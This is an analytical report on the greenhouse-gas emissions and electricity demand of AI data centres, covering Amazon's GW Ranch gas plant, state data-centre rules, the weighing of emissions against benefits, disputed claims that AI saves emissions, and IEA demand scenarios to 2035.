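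Ninety governments, companies and other organisations endorsed the COP31 AI pledge at its launch, but only nine were countries, and South Korea was the only large one. bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reported that Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse it. Amazon declined to comment and pointed to its own target, a 65% cut in the carbon intensity of its electricity between 2019 and 2030. That target doesn't limit Amazon's emissions from electricity, which would stay the same if its electricity use nearly tripled over the period.

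In *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), a World Resources Institute statement issued before the summit, Evan Tachovsky welcomed the pledge's direction but found no way in it to hold anyone to account. He asked for clean power, mandatory disclosure, and for companies to pay for their own grid upgrades.

About 80 countries have signed up to a global target to get 35% of final energy from electricity by 2035, up from just over 20% today. The target is meant to encourage heat pumps and electric cars, but a data centre running on gas-fired electricity also raises electricity's share of final energy. Progress towards the target could therefore include electricity use that replaces no fuel, which is a good reason to report data centres separately, as Verma and Covatariu propose.

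### How one gas plant locks in emissions

Lock-in means the future emissions that become likely once someone builds equipment that will run for decades. GW Ranch, a gas plant and data centre campus planned for Pecos County in West Texas, is a very large example. In January 2026, Texas gave its developer, Pacifico Energy, a permit to build the plant, which would supply only the campus and have no connection to the public grid. In August, Amazon confirmed that it was backing the project, which could become the country's largest single source of greenhouse gases, according to AFP's *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres* (2026).

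Lock-in happens mainly because the cost of building a plant stops affecting the choice of power supply once the plant is built. Suppose, using invented prices, that power from a new gas plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour (MWh), half for construction and half for fuel and upkeep, and that a clean supply costs $60. Before construction, the clean supply is $10 cheaper, so no carbon price is needed to make it competitive. Afterwards, the owner can't recover the construction money, so running the gas plant costs only another $35 per MWh, which is $25 less than switching. If the plant emits 0.45 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, a government would need a carbon price of about $56 a tonne to close that gap.

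Other commitments then build up around the plant. Lenders expect repayment, the campus needs power every hour, and a site without a grid connection can't simply change supplier. Amazon says it designed the campus to move to grid power once a connection is available. That would make switching easier, but the turbines would still be there and would be cheap to run.

The permit makes it possible to estimate how much CO2 is at stake:

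1. The application lists 33.2 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, in CO2e, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. These are US tons of 907 kg, so the total is 30.1 Mt.
2. The 35 turbines have a combined capacity of 7.65 gigawatts (GW). Running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year, they would generate 67 TWh. Dividing 30.1 Mt by 67 TWh gives about 450 grams per kWh, a plausible rate for gas turbines, so the permitted maximum roughly describes a plant that never slows down.
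3. The permit also gives a nominal delivered output of 5 GW, as Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*, points out. A steady 5 GW is 65% of capacity and comes to 43.8 TWh a year. At 450 grams per kWh, that emits 19.7 Mt.
4. Dividing each year's emissions by the 3.9 tonnes that one electric car saves a year in California gives the number of petrol cars to replace.

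| GW Ranch, fully built | Permitted maximum | Steady 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 67 TWh | 44 TWh |
| Emissions per year | 30.1 Mt | 19.7 Mt |
| Emissions over 30 years | about 900 Mt | about 590 Mt |
| Petrol cars to replace to offset one year | 7.7 million | 5.1 million |

The right-hand column is more realistic, since companies rarely emit as much as their permits allow. Nelder quotes a Bloomberg estimate for 126 GW of planned on-site gas plants, which works out at 2.5 Mt per GW at industry-standard running rates. At that rate GW Ranch would emit 19 Mt a year, almost the same result. If the campus drew only 80% of 5 GW on average, it would emit 16 Mt. These totals exclude methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

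The number of cars needed for the offset depends on how clean their electricity is. On power that emits 430 grams per kWh, each replacement saves only about 3.1 tonnes, so the offset takes 6.4 million cars. It would also work only if drivers would not have replaced those cars anyway, and if the replacements stayed electric for as long as the plant ran.

Amazon may never build the whole plant. In Inside Climate News' *Developer Calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the 'Largest Power Project'*, Rice University researcher Gabriel Collins says that some of the giant projects announced in Texas won't happen and that the rest will grow by about 100 megawatts at a time. According to Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon's campaign page *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*, the first gigawatt is due in 2027 and the project should approach 5 GW by 2031. If it grows by one gigawatt a year and then stays at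 5 GW, it will have emitted about 220 Mt by the end of 2039. Amazon has promised net-zero emissions by 2040, but even if it closed the plant to keep that promise, the plant would already have emitted more than a third of the 30-year total.

Pacifico has also said it will install up to 750 megawatts of solar panels there. In West Texas these might generate 2 TWh a year, less than 5% of what the campus would use.

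The plant's 20 Mt is only 0.3% of what the world's road vehicles emit, but it is a third of the 60 Mt estimated for all AI-focused data centres. In Masley's example, Kate's committee avoids 35 Mt by keeping a nuclear plant open for ten years. GW Ranch at 5 GW would cancel that saving in less than two years. One company can decide against the gas plant, while saving as much on the roads would require about five million car owners to act.

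The calculation shows why changing this plant now is cheaper than changing it in 2035, but not whether it is cheaper than replacing boilers now.

### When is it too late?

James Doty, who spent nearly 30 years at the Texas environmental regulator, thinks people can stop a data center's gas power plant only at the very start, before the state issues a permit. He was discussing OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, in Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026). The campus's developers first obtained minor permits, which need no public notice, for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. The next year they applied for a major permit to add 41 turbines. By then construction was well under way, and another former official called approval "a foregone conclusion".

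The campaigners against GW Ranch argue that Amazon can still stop even with a permit, because most of the pollution would come from phases it hasn't built. The plant becomes economically harder to abandon only as the company buys and installs turbines. But once the permit is issued, residents lose most of their legal power to block the plant, leaving mainly customers, employees and shareholders with a say unless the state changes its rules.

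### Rules adopted in 2025 and 2026

Several American states have acted without waiting for an international agreement. Minnesota and Oregon ordered regulators to make sure the power supplied to data centres fits the states' emissions targets. Michigan exempts very large data centres from sales tax only if they get 90% of their energy from clean sources within six years. A New York bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in July 2026 would require at least 90% renewable energy by 2040. Its author, Kristen Gonzalez, told Levy that companies able to spend billions on data centres can afford to build renewables too.

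Massachusetts went further in September. Ryan and Chediak (2026) report in *Massachusetts Will Require New Data Centers to Use Clean Energy* that developers of data centres with a peak demand above 25 megawatts must invest in their own clean generation or pay into a fund for the state's electricity customers. They must also win local approval before they apply for a state construction permit.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven data centre laws the same month. The laws require more disclosure of resource use, make developers pay for grid upgrades, and call for new clean power on the grid, according to Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). Newsom had vetoed earlier bills but changed his position as public opposition grew, according to CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026).

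The word "new" matters because if a data centre buys the output of an existing wind farm, the farm's former customers have to get their power elsewhere, possibly from gas. The data centre then reports low emissions while total emissions stay the same or rise.

Texas briefly paused environmental permits for data centers, though over worries about its grid rather than the climate. Associated Press' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott ordered the pause in August 2026 while officials carried out an audit. GW Ranch had received its permit seven months earlier. Some permitting continued despite the order. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks that followed. By mid-November, Abbott had lost his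 bid for re-election and the regulator was reviewing permits again, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026).

How a state enforces its rule determines which projects the rule covers. A clean-power condition on grid connection would not apply to GW Ranch, which is off the grid, and might encourage other developers to leave the grid too. Massachusetts ties its requirements to construction permits, which an off-grid campus also needs. Michigan's tax break can also apply to off-grid sites, but a company in enough of a hurry can give up the money and burn gas. A direct limit on emissions from on-site plants would apply whether or not a company connects to the grid or takes a tax break.

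### Wrong forecasts, dirtier grids and the power station

Nobody knows how much electricity AI will need, and one set of scenarios for data centres in 2050 ranges from 1,800 to 5,000 TWh. Rules designed for rapid growth could look misguided if demand collapses. Jenny Martos, who tracks gas projects for the research group Global Energy Monitor, said in a press release that it is "nearly impossible" to tell which proposed plants have a real chance of being built (quoted in Latitude Media, 2026).

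A state that builds power lines and gas plants for predicted demand will waste money if the demand never comes. Requiring each new data centre to bring clean power doesn't depend on a forecast, because the rule applies only to what companies build. Uncertainty about demand also weakens the lock-in argument somewhat. If the AI business shrank, an off-grid plant would have no other customer and might close, whereas a grid-connected plant could sell its power to others.

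Delay is a more serious drawback. Companies want power faster than developers can build wind and solar farms, which is largely why they turn to gas. Michigan's six-year allowance addresses this by letting a data centre open first and switch to clean electricity later. For a load the size of GW Ranch, getting 90% of the electricity from clean sources would cut annual emissions from about 20 Mt to 2 Mt. But the allowance also lets the company build the gas plant, and the cut then depends on the state being willing to enforce the deadline.

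Strict rules may also drive data centres elsewhere. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year on power that emits 250 grams of CO2 per kWh causes about 220,000 tonnes of emissions. If a new rule sent it to a Texas site with gas turbines at 450 grams, it would cause about 390,000 tonnes. The first state would report lower emissions even though global emissions had risen. Massachusetts has attracted few data centres, so its order risks little of this but will also prevent few emissions. Guterres avoids the problem by addressing companies, whose promises to use renewable power would apply wherever they built. But the largest American companies haven't yet signed even the much weaker Antalya pledge.

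In principle, a carbon price or an emissions limit on every power station is better than special rules for data centres, because the CO2 comes from power stations whether the electricity runs a chatbot or an air conditioner. Such a policy would treat both uses alike and leave people to decide what the electricity is for. Where a government enforces one, special rules for data centres add little. But Texas has permitted one plant to emit 30 Mt a year, and in August 2026 executives of American electric co-operatives were asking for the repeal of 2024 federal limits on gas plants, arguing that the limits made it harder to serve data centres. Waiting for a general policy would mean letting companies build plants like GW Ranch in the meantime. At GW Ranch, it hardly matters whether the rules apply to the power station or the data centre, because the power station exists only to run the data centre.

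## The case for judging energy by what it is used for

The arguments for starting with the large sectors and for acting early on AI both rank sources by their emissions, current or future. A third view judges energy use by what people get for it and whether the result itself raises or lowers emissions. On this view, the size of a source can neither justify nor condemn it, because one source can serve very different purposes. Road vehicles emit 6,000 Mt a year on trips that range from taking patients to hospital to driving teenagers round the block. One data centre may run both a search for new antibiotics and a spam campaign.

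### Needs and luxuries

In the early 1990s, economists were proposing to cut greenhouse gases wherever cuts were cheapest. The philosopher Henry Shue objected that the cheapest cut might be to a poor family's cooking fuel. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), he treated the fair allocation of emissions and the fair allocation of costs as separate questions. According to a University of Edinburgh account of a later talk by Shue, subsistence emissions are those people need to secure a basic right to subsistence, and luxury emissions are those beyond that.

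Shue was particularly worried about markets. Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions and polluters buy and sell permits, so someone heating a swimming pool could outbid someone boiling rice. According to the abstract of his later paper *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, Shue devised the distinction to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels from being outbid.

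Every sector uses energy for both needs and luxuries, so it is too crude to call heating a need and AI a luxury without looking at the particular use. Heating a home in January is a need, but using the same gas to heat an outdoor pool is not. An air conditioner may keep an elderly person alive through a heat wave in Delhi, or chill an empty hotel lobby. An AI model that reads X-rays in a clinic with no radiologist serves a need, while one that generates videos nobody watches to the end does not.

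Subsistence is also a low threshold. Most uses of AI exceed it, but so do most flights, most weekend drives and heating a spare bedroom. A luxury in Shue's sense can still have value, but it should be cut first when emissions have to fall.

Chad Vance, a philosopher at the College of William & Mary, points out that if a joyride is wrong because its CO2 harms people, then cooking a meal over gas harms them just as much per gram, yet hardly anyone calls that wrong. One answer is that the cook, unlike the driver, has no acceptable alternative, but that excuse no longer holds once an affordable alternative exists. Shue accepts something like this in a later paper. Because clean energy can now be as affordable as fossil fuel, he distinguishes subsistence energy from luxury energy. A family needs warmth, but it doesn't need a gas boiler to get it. Similarly, a hospital's AI may be essential even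 if the gas turbine that powers it is not.

Poor households still have a claim to protection from the costs of change. *Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present* considers how far Shue's distinction can still support this claim. The IEA warns that data centres could push up electricity prices where supply is tight, so they can raise the question of protection even when they emit little. If a pensioner turns down the heating because of higher prices, a luxury use of energy may have displaced a necessary one.

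The test is hard to apply to AI. A council can tell whether a pool is heated, but companies don't publish what their chips are working on, and no official could sort large numbers of useful videos from useless ones. Economists prefer to put a price on the harm and let users decide what is worth the price. This makes the comparison manageable, but it brings back Shue's original worry about who can afford to pay.

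### What a tonne of damage costs

To estimate the social cost of carbon, economists usually run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with a little more CO2. The extra warming leads to lost harvests, heat deaths, flooded property and other damage over several centuries. They put a price on each year's damage and then discount it, so that future harm counts for less than the same harm today.

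The estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide depends heavily on the discount rate. At 2% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $14 today, and at 3% it counts as $5. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 at $190 using a 2% rate. Its estimate was $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. Some economists have published estimates above $1,000. The calculations below use $200.

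damage = emissions × social cost of carbon

Google's median text query uses 0.24 watt-hours. If the electricity produces 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh, the query emits about 0.1 grams. If a tonne of CO2 does $200 of damage, that is about 0.002 cents of damage per query, or a dollar for every 50,000 queries. Someone paid $20 an hour earns 0.002 cents in about four thousandths of a second, so an answer that saves them one second is worth more than the damage it does, even at $1,000 a tonne.

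| Source | CO2 | Damage at $200 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| One text query | 0.1 g | 0.002 cents |
| One typed prompt to a coding agent (150 Wh) | 60 g | 1.2 cents |
| Heavy agent use for a year | 470 kg | $94 |
| Gas boiler for a year | 2,160 kg | $430 |
| Petrol car for a year | 4,560 kg | $910 |
| All AI-focused data centres for a year | 60 Mt | $12 billion |
| Heating the world's buildings for a year | 4,000 Mt | $800 billion |
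| Road transport for a year | 6,000 Mt | $1.2 trillion |

The $12 billion for AI depends on a rough estimate of its emissions. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) cites researcher Alex de Vries-Gao's estimate of 32.6 to 79.7 Mt for 2025, which would put the figure between $6.5 billion and $16 billion.

OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, more than the climate damage from the whole industry's electricity. The IEA reports that revenue at the major model providers grew fivefold in a year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. At $1,000 a tonne, however, the damage would be $60 billion, which is more than OpenAI's revenue.

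AI companies could probably afford to pay for the damage from their emissions. At $200 per tonne emitted and 430 grams per kWh, the damage comes to almost 9 cents per kWh, and adding that to the price of power would roughly double what many industrial customers pay. But the total of $12 billion is only 3% of the more than $400 billion that the largest technology companies invested in 2025.

Revenue is a poor measure of benefit, though. It leaves out what free users gain and what paying users gain beyond the price. Much of it also goes on chips, buildings and engineers that could have served some other purpose, so only what is left after those costs can count as a net benefit. Revenue also leaves out harms other than CO2, such as exhaust from gas turbines or the time people lose to spam.

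Judging AI by its total value can also hide a lot of waste. A diagnostic tool worth a billion dollars can make the whole industry look worthwhile even while millions of automated summaries go unread. The benefit of each use has to outweigh the damage it causes, and features that companies switch on by default are the most likely to fail that test, because nobody chose to pay for them.

Revenue also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A dollar from a rich customer counts as much as a dollar from a poor one, while much of the damage falls on people who are poor or not yet born. Heating easily passes the same test, since people would surely pay more than $800 billion a year to keep warm.

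Revenue can even count a climate harm as a benefit. When an oil company buys software that helps it find more oil, the sale adds to AI's revenue, but the $12 billion does not account for the emissions from burning that oil.

### Savings from existing tools

AI can change emissions far beyond the data centre, and estimates range from billions of tonnes saved to billions of tonnes added. In 2025 the IEA estimated that wide adoption of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings would save 1,400 Mt of CO2 in 2035, four times what it expected data centres to emit in its central case.

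The estimate rests on many modest improvements. Better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning saves around 10% of a building's energy. Better routes and driving save 5 to 10% of a vehicle's energy, and a better fuel mix improves a cement plant's efficiency by more than 2%. According to Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of the IEA's report, self-driving trucks use 10 to 20% less fuel, and AI could save 1.5 EJ in road freight by 2035, around 4% of the freight total. The IEA left out any scientific breakthroughs AI might bring.

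In 2026 the IEA estimated that AI could save more than 13 EJ of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy use. That equals about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. This comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because much of the saving would be fuel rather than electricity. Comparing CO2 emissions is fairer. At today's average of 74 Mt per EJ of final energy, saving 13 EJ would avoid about 960 Mt, against the 350 Mt that the agency projects for data centres in 2035. Companies would have to achieve a little over a third of the potential savings to offset those emissions.

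It is very uncertain whether they will. The 13 EJ figure depends on barriers to adoption falling, and energy companies told the IEA that the largest was a lack of digital skills. Others include scattered data, privacy rules and machines that aren't connected to a network. Policies for open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. In its 2025 analysis, the IEA saw "no momentum" towards widespread adoption and warned that the total effect could be marginal.

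Savings at one site don't always reduce total energy use, either. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) separates the energy AI saves per unit of output, the rebound when cheaper output leads people to use more, and the energy used by new services. It cites savings of 8 to 40% from AI building management, 10 to 40% from pilots in industrial process control, and 8 to 10% from UPS's delivery routing system. But it also cites a meta-analysis that found too little evidence to assume such gains reduce industry's total energy use.

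Economic growth could undo the savings as well. The IEA report that puts the saving at 3% also estimates that growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. On those numbers alone, AI could lower or raise energy use. John Sterman of MIT Sloan used the climate simulator En-ROADS to test a larger boom. He found that if AI eventually made the world economy 25% bigger, expected warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. But that growth would also bring more medicine, housing and other things people value. Judging energy by its use means counting those gains along with the extra warming.

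### The larger estimate from Stern and colleagues

*Green and intelligent* (2025), by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, gives a much higher estimate. They modelled power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together cause nearly half the world's emissions. They concluded that effective use of AI could cut these sectors' annual emissions by 3,200 to 5,400 Mt of CO2e by 2035, according to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*.

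The researchers compared this saving with the emissions from the electricity used by all AI, not only by the tools that save energy. Changemakr Asia reports their estimate of AI's own emissions as 400 to 1,600 Mt. Subtracting the highest emissions from the lowest saving still leaves a net cut of 1,600 Mt. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) says such figures are likely "substantial underestimates" because they cover only part of the economy.

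According to the paper, AI can do more than fine-tune existing machines. For instance, it might help scientists study molecular structures and so develop alternatives to meat sooner. The benefit could be large, but it is hard to attribute to AI. People might have switched to the new foods anyway, perhaps a few years later, in which case AI would account only for the benefit of switching earlier.

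A claim by Google shows how easily AI's savings can be overstated. The company's 2025 environmental report said a mapping tool for rooftop solar panels would help its partners cut 6 Mt of emissions, about 6,000 times what running the tool emits. According to Beyond Fossil Fuels, which cites the report's footnotes, the 6 Mt includes all the emissions the panels avoid. If 1% of the owners installed panels because of the tool, the saving due to AI would be 0.06 Mt, which is still 60 times the tool's emissions.

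### What the claims cite

For *The AI Climate Hoax*, written for Beyond Fossil Fuels, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) recorded the best evidence cited for each of 154 claims that some use of AI reduces emissions. The claims came from eight prominent sources, including two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and publications from Google and Microsoft. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, 29% cited corporate publications, and 36% cited nothing. The rest relied on news media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers.

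Some of the references were very weak. The IEA stated that AI can prevent up to half of material waste in construction, and Joshi traced this claim to the website of a cost-estimating company, which offered no primary evidence. Google told policymakers that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. That figure came from a consulting firm's blog post, which based it on "experience with clients".

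Joshi's percentages measure how well these documents support their claims, not how many of the claims are true. A claim without a citation may be correct, and each claim counts equally whether it concerns a thousand tonnes or a billion. Joshi also didn't test the IEA's or Stern's models, so his review doesn't refute the 1,400 Mt or 3,200 Mt figures, but it does give good reason to treat them as possibilities. A Google spokesperson replied that the company's estimates rest on "a robust substantiation process", according to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*.

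Some savings are backed by measurements. The UN Environment Programme uses AI to spot methane leaks in satellite data and alerts governments and oil companies so they can fix them. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that the resulting repairs have had a climate benefit comparable to taking almost 24 million petrol cars off the road for a year. At 4.6 tonnes a car, that is about 110 Mt of CO2e, nearly twice the estimated annual emissions of all AI-focused data centres. AI is only partly responsible for this benefit, which also depended on the satellites and repair crews. The total also varies with the period over which methane is compared with CO2, since methane warms the planet intensely but breaks down within decades.

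### Why chatbots can't take credit for leak detectors

The methane system also shows the main weakness in the industry's defence. The system is narrow AI, a program trained for one task, and it could go on finding leaks if every chatbot shut down. In Joshi's review, 150 of the 154 claims concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as forecasting, image recognition and industrial control. The other four came from a 2023 Microsoft publication. One was that a coding assistant helps programmers write code faster, which is a climate benefit only if the code helps the climate.

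Joshi's categories exaggerate the split a little, because he counted a chatbot trained only on climate reports as traditional AI. But the difference in energy use is large. He cites Schneider Electric scenarios in which generative AI, which produces text, images and video, uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. If that ratio applied today, traditional AI would account for only 4 to 9 of the 60 Mt.

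Suppose narrow tools emit 5 Mt and save 100 Mt, while chatbots and agents emit 55 Mt and save nothing. A report on "AI" would show a net saving of 40 Mt, but shutting down the chatbots and agents would raise that saving to 95 Mt. An activity's effect on the climate is the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it, and adding it to a more useful activity hides that difference. As David Rolnick, a co-founder of the group Climate Change AI, wrote in a post quoted by Beyond Fossil Fuels, "We can have the former without the latter".

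Large models may still earn such credit. An agent might write control software for a factory that couldn't afford a programmer, or help chemists find a better battery. Money spent on chips for chatbots may also make narrow tools cheaper. General-purpose AI could reduce emissions in all these ways, but somebody has to show that the savings happened and wouldn't have happened otherwise. *Net Zero needs AI* (2025), on Microsoft's research site, goes much further and calls net-zero emissions by 2050 "out of reach" without AI. Even if reaching that target did require AI methane detectors and grid forecasts, that wouldn't by itself justify the energy spent on video generators.

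### Enabled emissions from oil and gas

AI also helps companies produce fossil fuels. The industry's critics use the term "enabled emissions" for emissions that a technology causes by helping others emit more. Emily Atkin's *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (2026) gives the example of a partnership that Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced in 2019, which they said could raise Exxon's output by up to 50,000 barrels a day. That is about 18 million barrels a year. At 0.43 tonnes of CO2e per barrel, the oil would emit almost 8 Mt a year, around an eighth of the estimate for all AI-focused data centres.

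Not all of that would be additional. More oil from Exxon lowers the price a little, so other producers pump less. If every two extra barrels displaced one elsewhere, the net effect would be 4 Mt. Ignoring this displacement can produce enormous estimates. *Counting own goals* (2026) takes the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate that existing fields could yield 470 to 1,000 billion more barrels by 2050 and converts it into 7,800 to 16,600 Mt of CO2e a year. But even the lower figure means 18 billion barrels a year, about half of current world production, and much of that would surely replace other oil. The paper also cautions that its case studies can't establish a general causal link between digital technology and fossil fuel output.

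Will Alpine, Holly Alpine and two economic modellers tried to account for such market responses in a 2026 paper in *npj Climate Action*. The Alpines used to work at Microsoft and now run a campaign against enabled emissions. One of their co-authors, Maksym Chepeliev, is an economist at Purdue University who works on the model they used. The study proceeded as follows:

1. The researchers collected evidence and forecasts of how much AI improves productivity in fossil fuels and in renewable energy.
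2. They entered these gains into a computable general equilibrium model, which represents the world economy as linked markets. A gain in productivity lets an industry produce more from the same labour and equipment.
3. The model adjusted prices until supply matched demand in every market. Cheaper oil attracts more buyers, and so does cheaper wind power.
4. They compared CO2 emissions across 64 scenarios, aligned with the IEA's projections for 2035.

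When the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries adopted AI at a similar pace, emissions rose by 470 to 1,800 Mt a year, or 1.2 to 4.8% of 2024 energy emissions, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. At $200 a tonne, that is $94 billion to $360 billion of damage a year, 8 to 30 times the damage from AI's own electricity. Fossil fuel gains alone added 600 to 2,400 Mt, according to Kurs' *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*, and renewables offset only part of this.

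The net increase is about 3 to 10 times the 180 Mt that data centres emit. News reports often say it is 3 to 13 times, but that multiple applies only to the fossil fuel gains, as Common Dreams correctly states.

Productivity in renewables would have to rise four to five times as much as in fossil fuels to keep emissions level. Much of this imbalance comes from the size of the fossil fuel industry. It supplies over 80% of primary energy, so a 1% gain there affects at least four times as much energy as a 1% gain in all other sources. The researchers also argue that oil companies can apply AI to existing fields immediately, whereas renewables must wait for new power lines, storage and sites.

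### Objections to the oil and gas estimate

TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026) points out that the results are modelled effects, not measured emissions. The model covers only CO2, so it leaves out methane, including any leaks that AI helps to stop. It also omits possible breakthroughs in fusion or long-duration storage. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised the authors, told Axios in *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) that he didn't know how anyone could anticipate and model those. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it means the study compares established uses of AI in oil with only some of its possible benefits for clean energy.

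Other modelling supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size uncertain. In *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026), a 1% rise in fossil fuel productivity cuts the price of fossil energy by about 0.9% and raises emissions, but extraction grows by only about 0.03%. How much more fuel people burn depends on how strongly they respond to price and how easily producers can expand, and models differ widely in their assumptions about both.

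A high enough carbon price could also remove most of this effect without regulating AI. In the Alpines' model, according to Kurs, AI still added about 700 Mt a year at a carbon price of $80 a tonne, but only about 100 Mt at $308.

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, told Axios that its members are producing more energy "while reducing emissions". That may be true of their wells and refineries, but most of oil's emissions come from customers burning it. Brian Janous, who worked with Holly Alpine at Microsoft and now develops data centres, expects clean technology to win anyway and would rather concentrate on how AI can help it. Even if he is right, AI-assisted drilling could delay that outcome, and the CO2 emitted in the meantime would stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

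In *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*, an interview with Holly Alpine and Chepeliev, David Roberts (2026) raised another objection, that competitors might take over Microsoft's oil contracts if it gave them up. In that case, a boycott by one company would achieve little, and Microsoft would be responsible for much less of the oil. But the estimate for AI as a whole would still hold, because it covers the effect of the technology regardless of who sells it. The case for a rule that binds every supplier would also be stronger.

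Many of the tools that oil companies use, such as programs that interpret seismic surveys, are also narrow AI. If the benefits of methane detectors don't count in favor of chatbots, the emissions these programs enable shouldn't count against chatbots either, and oil companies would still use the programs if people gave up chatbots. The distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI is becoming less clear, however. Roberts links to news of a deal under which ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, will deploy agents from OpenAI. If those agents help ADNOC produce oil that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, the resulting emissions should be attributed to general-purpose AI.

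## How far AI's electricity demand and emissions will grow

AI's electricity use has so far been growing quickly. The IEA found that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused data centres 50% more, while world electricity demand rose by 3%. If AI's use were about to level off, knowing its present emissions would be enough to settle most of the disagreement between Masley and the supporters of early action.

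Data centres' electricity use grew quickly in 2025 but accounted for only roughly a twelfth of the increase in world demand, about 70 TWh out of about 830 TWh. AI-focused sites made up three quarters of that 70 TWh. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that demand from electric vehicles grew even faster, by 38%. Most of the world's extra demand, however, came from industry, household appliances and commercial buildings.

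If electricity use by AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year, it would rise from 155 TWh in 2025 to about 1,200 TWh in 2030 and 8,900 TWh in 2035, more than a quarter of all the electricity the world generates today. Growth has to slow at some point, and forecasters differ mainly over when.

### Why better efficiency hasn't reduced the total

AI's electricity use depends on how much energy a task takes, how many tasks people run, and what kind of tasks they are. For each kind of task, the sum is simple:

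electricity = number of tasks × energy per task

The IEA estimates that better chips and software have recently cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year. But people are increasingly using AI to make videos and run agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how total energy use can rise even when each task needs less. Suppose people send a billion text queries a day at 0.3 Wh each. A year later, every kind of task needs a tenth as much energy, and people run three times as many tasks. In one scenario, all the tasks are still text queries. In the other, 1% are agent tasks, each of which uses 500 times as much energy as a text query.

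| | Year 1 | Year 2, text only | Year 2, 1% agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Energy per text query | 0.3 Wh | 0.03 Wh | 0.03 Wh |
| Energy per agent task | none run | none run | 15 Wh |
| Electricity a day | 300 MWh | 90 MWh | about 540 MWh |

Electricity use falls by 70% with text alone, but rises by 80% if one task in every hundred is an agent task. One in two hundred would be enough to cancel the efficiency gain.

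Something like this seems to have happened in 2025. Major AI companies reported three times as many active users as the year before. If each user had kept doing the same things with a tenth of the energy, electricity use would have fallen to about 0.3 times its earlier level. At AI-focused data centres, it rose to 1.5 times. The remaining factor of five must have come from people running more and heavier tasks and from companies training new models. This calculation is crude because nobody publishes how often people use AI or for what, but only a very large error could account for the whole factor.

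Efficiency also increases the number of tasks, because people find more uses for AI when each task is cheaper. As long as customers are waiting for computing power, a company that halves the energy per task will run twice as many tasks rather than switch off half its chips. For the next few years, then, electricity use depends mostly on how many chips companies can install and connect to power. Efficiency would start to reduce the total only if people ran out of tasks for AI or money to pay for them. The IEA's projection depends on that not happening, since the agency says in its slides that the growth "rests on the rise of new modes" of using AI.

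### The scenarios to 2035

The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* sets out four cases for data centres. The last column shows growth rates from the 2025 figure of 485 TWh.

| IEA case | What it assumes | Use in 2035 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | People take up AI slowly, and shortages delay construction | about 700 TWh | 4% |
| High Efficiency | As much demand for digital services as in the central case, with faster progress in chips, software and buildings | about 970 TWh | 7% |
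| Base (central) | Present rules and the industry's current outlook | about 1,200 TWh | 9% |
| Lift-Off | Faster uptake of AI, and suppliers and grids that keep pace | about 1,700 TWh | 14% |

Lift-Off, the highest of the four cases, is about 45% above the central one and would take data centres to around 4.4% of the world's electricity, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. Demand doesn't keep growing at 2025's rate of 17% in any of the four cases. Only in Lift-Off does it grow faster than the average since 2017, which Gabbatiss gives as about 12% a year.

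In the IEA's central case, data centres' electricity use rises from 485 TWh to 950 TWh in 2030 and 1,200 TWh in 2035. Growth slows abruptly, from 14% a year before 2030 to less than 5% a year after. The years before 2030 are easier to forecast because companies have already ordered many of the chips and started on many of the buildings. The slowdown comes in the years that are hardest to forecast, and the IEA warned in its 2026 update that use after 2030 could be higher.

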